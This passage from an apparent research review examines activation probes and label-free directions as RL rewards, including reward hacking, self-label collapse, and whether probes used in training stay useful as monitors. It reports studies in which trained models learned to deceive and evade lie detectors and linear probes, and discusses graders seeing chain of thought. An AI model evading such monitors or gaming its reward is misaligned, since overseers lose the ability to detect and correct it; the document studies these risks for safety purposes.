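| None | 78.1 | 58.9 | 62.0 |
| Ordinary reward model | 78.7 | 59.3 | 62.5 |
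| Best other reward model | 79.3 | 61.2 | 64.7 |
| SparseRM | 79.9 | 60.4 | 65.2 |

Filtering with activations improved results by 1.5 to 3.2 points, but the best of the other reward models, which fine-tuned a language model through small added sets of weights, helped about as much. The gain seems to come mainly from adding a second, reasonably accurate judgment, which activations can provide with little compute.

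The particular directions also mattered less than the labels. When Liu and colleagues replaced the chosen vectors with random ones and trained the same small network, its accuracy on preference pairs fell only from 94.4% to 93.0% on SafeRLHF and from 93.6% to 90.7% on TruthfulQA. A supervised network can recover most of the information it needs from 256 random projections, whereas a label-free method has to find one good direction.

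### Activation scores in reinforcement learning

No published study appears to have trained a language model with a label-free utility, harmfulness or quality direction as its only reward. Label-free rewards usually come from the model's output. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) divides the label-free rewards that a model generates itself into two types. One type rewards confidence, based on output probabilities, and the other rewards agreement between several answers to the same question. *VSPO* (2026) uses concept directions during GRPO, but it adds them to the activations to make the sampled responses more varied.

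Xie and colleagues ran the closest test of using an activation reading as the whole reward. They score answers to science questions against a rubric of about seven weighted criteria per question. For each criterion, a frozen Qwen3-1.7B reads the question, the answer and the criterion, and a linear probe on the last token's activation estimates the probability that the answer meets the criterion. The reward is the weighted average of these probabilities. They trained the probe on labels from GPT-4o, which made 3,766 judgements on 500 responses for about $2.43.

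GRPO with this reward raised the rubric score of a 4-billion-parameter model from 0.232 to 0.643. Using the written verdicts of an 8-billion-parameter judge as the reward instead raised it to 0.594, and the verdicts took 10.7 times as much computing time to produce. GPT-4o did both the labelling and the final scoring, so the trained model may partly have learned GPT-4o's scoring preferences. Two other checks suggest the improvement was real. In a blind comparison, members of the research team preferred the trained model's answer on 72 of 100 questions. The model's accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, also rose from 33.5% to 38.8%.

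More accurate probes did not produce better models. The probes on the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models agreed with GPT-4o slightly more often than the probe on the 1.7-billion-parameter model, but the models trained on their rewards scored only 0.588 and 0.506. Xie and colleagues suggest that the probes on the larger models gave many responses nearly the maximum reward, which left GRPO little variation to learn from. The logistic function compresses high scores toward that maximum, while a raw projection score has no upper limit. Using the score from before the logistic function would test this explanation, although an unlimited reward could cause other problems.

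*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) uses activations to reduce false claims. Probes on a frozen copy of Gemma-3-12B flag doubtful claims, the model being trained keeps, retracts or corrects each one, and further probes score the result. Gemini 2.5 Pro provided the labels for the probes, partly using web search. The method multiplies the probe score by a language model's ratings of legibility and relevance to get the reward.

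The complete system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model, but it included monitoring and best-of-32 selection. Prasad and colleagues attribute only 10 of those 58 points to the trained model making fewer errors in the first place. Adding the same monitoring to the original model and inserting its corrections into the text already reduced false claims by about 31%.

Reinforcement learning can also work without human preference labels when the reward comes from a trained model. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), a model generates its own labels using a procedure that favours coherent sets of labels, and a reward model is trained on them. An assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet and trained with this reward model matched, on average, one whose reward model was trained on production-quality human labels. It scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics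 and coding.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) applies the same procedure to moral judgements. The resulting reward model was 71.3–75.4% accurate, close to the accuracy of one trained on human labels, and the researchers used it for reinforcement learning. Gadetsky and colleagues trained step-level reward models without human labels, and these also worked as rewards for reasoning. Training was more robust with them than with a reward model trained on correct labels.

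A label-free direction therefore has to be judged against other label-free rewards as well as human labels. The rubric experiment could provide a direct comparison with few changes. For each criterion, one prompt would state that the answer meets it and another that it doesn't. The first principal component of the centred differences between their activations would replace the trained probe, and a few known cases would be enough to fix its sign. Everything else, including the model being trained and the final scoring, could stay the same.

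## What happens when a model is trained to raise the score

Researchers measure a direction's accuracy on text that existed before training, so high accuracy does not guarantee that a model trained to raise the score will write good text.

### Why an accurate reading can fail as a target

The score of a response is S = Q + E, where Q is its quality on the same scale and E is the error. Choosing responses with a high S favours both high quality and positive errors. If Q and E are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, on average half of the difference in score between two responses is error. The correlation between S and Q is then 0.71, which corresponds to a direction with 75% pairwise accuracy.

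These errors only slow progress, because quality still rises with the score. Rare responses with very large errors are more dangerous, as they were in best-of-N. Reinforcement learning produces more such responses when β is lower, because β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model.

Suppose 1 response in 1,000 scores 6 standard deviations above average but has a quality 2 standard deviations below average. The others follow the normal model with 75% accuracy. The table shows the average score and quality, in standard deviations, after weighting each response by the ideal solution's factor of e^(s/β).

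| Penalty β | Share of flawed responses | Average score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 1.7% | 0.60 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 20% | 1.98 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 96% | 5.83 | −1.85 |

The score rises at every step, while quality rises a little and then falls far below where it started. A developer watching only the score would think training was going well.

The calculation also assumes that training only changes how often the model writes responses it could already produce. In practice, training can lead to text the original model would almost never have written. Suppose a direction gives accuracy a weight of 0.6 and a reassuring tone a weight of 0.8. If accurate answers in the test set also tend to be reassuring, the direction ranks them highly. During training, a model that becomes 2 units more reassuring gains 1.6 points without becoming more accurate.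 The same problem would arise if the direction found by PCA reflected some other feature instead of quality.

Developers can check whether the score has become less accurate during training by collecting new human judgements on pairs of the current model's responses. With 200 pairs, an accuracy of 75% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so a fall to 60% would be easy to notice. This requires some preference labels, but only to test the score.

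### Frozen and live reading models

The reading model can be a separate network whose weights stay fixed, or the network under training. Write φ for the fixed weights and θ for the weights that training changes. The reward for a response y is then one of

frozen: r(y) = v·h_φ(y)

live: r(y) = v·h_θ(y).

When the reading model is frozen, a given text always gets the same score. Training can raise the reward only by changing the text, so a person can read the changes that raised it. Some texts may score too high, either because the direction encodes the wrong property or because the text is unlike anything in the tests. The reading model also doesn't update during training, so if the trained model gains knowledge that its frozen copy lacks, the copy may give correct answers lower scores.

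With a live reading, training can change the score of an unchanged text. If training shifts an activation by one unit along v, where v has length 1, the score rises by 1. GRPO subtracts the group average, so a shift that affects all responses equally would cancel, but a shift that affects only some of them would not. A live reading can therefore fail in every way a frozen one can, and the representation can also stop meaning what it meant when the researchers tested it.

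The risk depends on how the score enters training. If it is a penalty in the loss, the gradient passes through the activations and adjusts them directly. If reinforcement learning treats the score as a plain number, the update makes high-scoring text more likely and changes the activations only indirectly. Indirect changes can still make a direction outdated, as Chua and colleagues found when they had to re-extract theirs every 200 steps. Scoring a fixed set of texts throughout training can detect this, because any change in their scores must come from the network.

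Live readings can capture properties of the model that are not properties of the text, such as whether the model believes what it is writing. A frozen copy can only indicate whether the copy treats the statement as true. Wehner and Fritz (2025) argue in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* that probes are valuable in training because they can reward the internal process behind an answer as well as the answer. A developer who freezes the reading model for safety gives up much of that benefit.

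### Collapse under self-generated labels

A model can also supply its own reward through its answers. Although this reward doesn't come from activations, it shows what can happen when its source changes along with the model.

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, trained three Qwen3 models on mathematics problems with GRPO. Each model wrote several solutions to each problem and was rewarded for those that reached the most common answer, which served as the label. Performance improved at first, then fell rapidly. The majority answers had been growing less accurate before the fall. Performance remained stable when the researchers masked the wrong majority labels, which requires knowing the true answers, so the wrong labels were the main cause of the collapse.

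Suppose a model writes 8 solutions to a problem: 5 reach the same wrong answer, 2 reach the right one, and 1 reaches a different wrong one. Majority voting rewards the first 5. After GRPO rescales the rewards, each of those 5 gets 0.77 and the other three get −1.29. With true labels, the 2 correct solutions would get 1.73 and the other six −0.58. Training on the majority vote therefore makes the correct solutions less likely, and the wrong majority will probably be larger next time.

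This feedback doesn't fully explain the collapse. If training on one problem didn't affect the model's answers to others, training would mostly strengthen the initial majority answer to each problem, and accuracy would level off near the labels' initial accuracy. But the labels themselves got worse, so learning wrong answers to some problems presumably damaged the model's answers to others.

True labels for only some of the problems can help if the developer chooses those problems well. Wang and colleagues trained small classifiers to predict which majority answers were reliable and which corrections would change the update most. The classifiers' inputs included final-layer activations, the distribution of answers and response lengths. They obtained true labels for 20% of the problems, kept the majority labels that seemed reliable and dropped the rest. This consistently outperformed training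 on majority votes alone and came much closer to the results of training with every true label. In a separate comparison, correcting randomly chosen errors did not prevent the collapse.

Outside evidence can play a similar part. *Self-Induced Outcome Potential* (Hu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) trains agents that search for information before they answer. Hu, Dai and colleagues warn that a wrong answer can become the majority if the model has a consistent bias or the search returns misleading evidence. Their method groups answers by meaning, multiplies each group's share of the votes by e^(ηr), and rescales the shares to add up to 1. Here r measures how well the search results support the answer, and η sets the strength of the correction. If a wrong answer has 60% of the votes and support of 0.2, while the right one has 40% and support of 0.8, then with η = 1 the right answer gets about 55%.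 On seven question-answering benchmarks, the method beat other label-free rewards and approached the average performance of training with correct answers.

A frozen direction avoids the worst part of this loop, because changes in the trained model don't affect the score of a given text. Training still reinforces the direction's mistakes, but it can't create new ones in the reading model. The loop returns if the developer reads activations from the model being trained, regularly replaces the reading model with the latest version, or re-extracts the direction from that version. The answer direction that Maiya and colleagues extracted would be particularly vulnerable, since it seems to reflect which answer the reading model judges correct, and training that changed this judgement would also change the reward.

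### Results with probes as rewards

The available experiments used supervised probes, so they test activation readings as training signals but not label-free extraction.

Wehner and Fritz tried both designs on a version of Gemma-3-1B that had not gone through alignment training. They had the model respond to toxic online comments and labelled the responses with a separate toxicity classifier. They fitted each probe to 500 labelled responses, using each response's average activation at layer 20.

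In the frozen design, the original model wrote five responses to each of 10,000 prompts. For each prompt, DPO used the response with the lowest toxicity score as the preferred one and the response with the highest score as the rejected one. In the table, held-out probes are those not used in training, and refitted probes are new ones fitted to the trained model's activations.

| Score used to choose pairs | Toxic responses | AUC, training probes | AUC, held-out probes | AUC, refitted probes |
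|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |

The original model's responses were toxic 23% of the time, so training on any of the three scores reduced toxicity. Surprisingly, probes worked better after training on probe scores than after training on the text classifier's scores. Wehner and Fritz suggest that preference training on probe scores creates pressure to keep the features that the probes use. Alternatively, the few toxic responses left after classifier training may have been borderline cases, which are harder to detect. Wehner and Fritz ran each condition only once and measured toxicity on 100 prompts, which gives a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the differences between 11%, 14% and 15% are too small to rank the methods.

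In the live design, the model learned to predict toxic comments while a penalty discouraged activations that a probe classified as toxic:

L = L_LM + λ·p_probe(h_θ).

L_LM is the ordinary loss for predicting text, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The probe's weights stayed fixed, but the gradient passed through the probe into the model. Since the training text was also fixed, the model could lower the penalty only by changing its activations. Toxicity rose from 22% to 38% without the penalty and to 35% with it, and the gap between 38% and 35% is well within sampling error. With the penalty, the training probes had an AUC of 0.942–0.958, compared with 0.974 without it, and refitted probes reached 0.957–0.973. The penalty therefore had little measurable benefit here, but the activations remained nearly as informative about toxicity.

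*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) studies a case in which the labels favour bad behaviour. The dataset contains about 65,000 conversations, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer about facts stated in the prompt. Cundy and Gleave used truth labels for 5% of the examples to fit a logistic regression to the activations of the original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then applied this lie detector to the rest. Simulated annotators gave a truthful answer 1 point, a detected lie −1 and an undetected lie 2. With these scores, annotators following the Bradley-Terry model would prefer an undetected lie to the truth 73% of the time.

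The detector influenced only the preference labels. DPO trained on these labels directly, while GRPO used a reward model trained on them. When the detector caught 95% of lies, the model trained with GRPO lied in 8% of its answers. When it caught less than about 70%, models trained with GRPO learned to evade the detector and lied in more than 85% of their answers. With realistic detectors, models trained with DPO lied in less than 25% of their answers. Cundy and Gleave attribute the difference mainly to exploration, because GRPO trains on new answers that the model generates, while DPO learns from a fixed set.

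With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, the deception rate fell towards zero as β, the weight of the penalty for moving away from the original model, increased. A more accurate reward model generally made deception worse at a given detection rate. This makes sense because the labels contained the detector's mistakes, and a better reward model learned those mistakes more precisely.

Label-free directions are far less accurate than this detector. If the scores of good and bad responses are normally distributed with equal variance, catching 90% of bad responses while wrongly flagging 1% of good ones requires a pairwise accuracy of about 99.5%. A direction with 75% accuracy would catch only 37% of bad responses even if it wrongly flagged 10% of good ones. The thresholds from the lie-detector experiment may not apply here, because its simulated annotators gave a bonus for undetected lies.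 Still, the comparison suggests a direction with typical label-free accuracy should not be the only safeguard against a behaviour that the rest of the reward encourages.

Prasad and colleagues had better results when they used probes on a frozen model to reward corrections and retractions of false claims. After 360 steps, the model made fewer false claims but about as many claims overall, averaging 63.4 per response compared with 63.6 before. In a blind comparison of 1,000 pairs, Gemini chose the trained model's response 50.9% of the time, so there was no obvious loss of general quality. Most benchmark scores barely changed, though accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 69.2% to 67.2%.

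Several parts of the design probably helped. A high probe score was not enough to earn a high reward, because the reward also depended on legibility and relevance ratings. Prasad and colleagues also adjusted the reward to keep corrections and retractions near a ratio of 60 to 40, because they expected good retractions to be easier to learn. Without this constraint, a model might retract claims it could have corrected. Gemini supplied the probes' labels and graded the final results, so its mistakes could affect both, although the researchers audited its judgements by hand.

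The reward was also much cheaper than repeated fact-checking. Scoring the first 300 steps cost about $3,818 in computing, while the researchers estimate that Gemini with web search would have cost about $344,064. A developer could therefore use the probe for most responses and still pay for careful checks on a sample.

### Can the score remain an independent check?

Developers also use activation readings to monitor models, and many researchers object to rewarding a signal that they may later need for monitoring. The objection applies even if the model never learns to evade the probe. Suppose that 20% of a model's responses are bad and a probe catches 90% of them. If training removes every response that the probe catches, bad responses fall from 20% to about 2.4% of the total, but the probe catches none of those that remain. A developer can then no longer take the lack of flagged responses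 as evidence that the model is safe.

A second detector with independent errors would still catch 90% of the remaining bad responses, but two probes fitted to the same labels are likely to share some mistakes. The held-out probes in the toxicity experiment were fitted to different examples, but the same text classifier labelled all the examples and judged the final responses. High agreement between those probes therefore provides little information about kinds of toxicity that the classifier misses.

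The problem gets worse if the model learns to evade the probe. Wehner and Fritz cite Gupta and Jenner (2025), in which models trained with reinforcement learning learned to evade standard linear probes, though probes with certain other architectures were more resistant. This result is directly relevant because reading a single direction is a standard linear method.

The case for using internal signals rests on checks that still worked after training. Prasad and colleagues used separate probes, which were not part of the reward, to find false claims. On the trained model's own activations, these probes found 61% of its false claims, and 88% of the claims they flagged were false. The reward probes also selected responses equally well using the trained model's activations or the original model's, although this comparison used one training run. The researchers conclude that learning the intended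 behaviour was easier for the model than evading the probe, but accept that longer training could change this.

A developer may be able to recover a check by refitting it after training. In both of Wehner and Fritz's designs, probes fitted after probe-based training still detected toxicity accurately, so the activations still contained that information. However, refitting a supervised probe requires reliable labels for the trained model's behaviour, which are easy to get for toxic language but not for a lie that annotators fail to notice. A label-free method that uses PCA can recover the direction only if the property remains a prominent source of variation. Training can reduce that variation by making bad responses rare, so a researcher may have to supply examples of them.

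Cundy and Gleave found that the original detector still scored many lies from some of their deceptive models higher than truthful answers, so a stricter threshold would have caught those lies but raised more false alarms. They recommend detectors that catch more than 90% of lies, strong penalties for diverging from an honest reference model, algorithms that explore less, and additional monitors that are not used in training. Those monitors also need protection from indirect use, because a developer who repeatedly discards training runs that a held-out probe flags and keeps the rest is using the probe to select models.

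A similar dispute concerns the chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before its answer. In September 2026, OpenAI set out early guidelines for reinforcement learning in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI recommends that automated graders not see the chain of thought, so that models don't learn to evade monitors that read it. The recommendation does not cover activations.

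OpenAI had earlier disclosed that some graders saw the chain of thought during the training of recent models. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, examines the evidence that this did not damage monitoring and mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis. Exposing the chain of thought to a grader therefore doesn't always ruin monitoring, but developers have to test for damage. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes tests, run during training and before deployment, of how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behaviour.

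The same tests would be useful for activations, which OpenAI's monitoring system examines first, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The chain of thought is more like a live reading than a frozen one, because the model being trained produces the text that the monitor reads. A frozen reading model that scores only finished answers puts no direct pressure on the trained model's activations. But if both models started from the same weights, a text that a probe on one scores too highly will probably also mislead a probe on the other.
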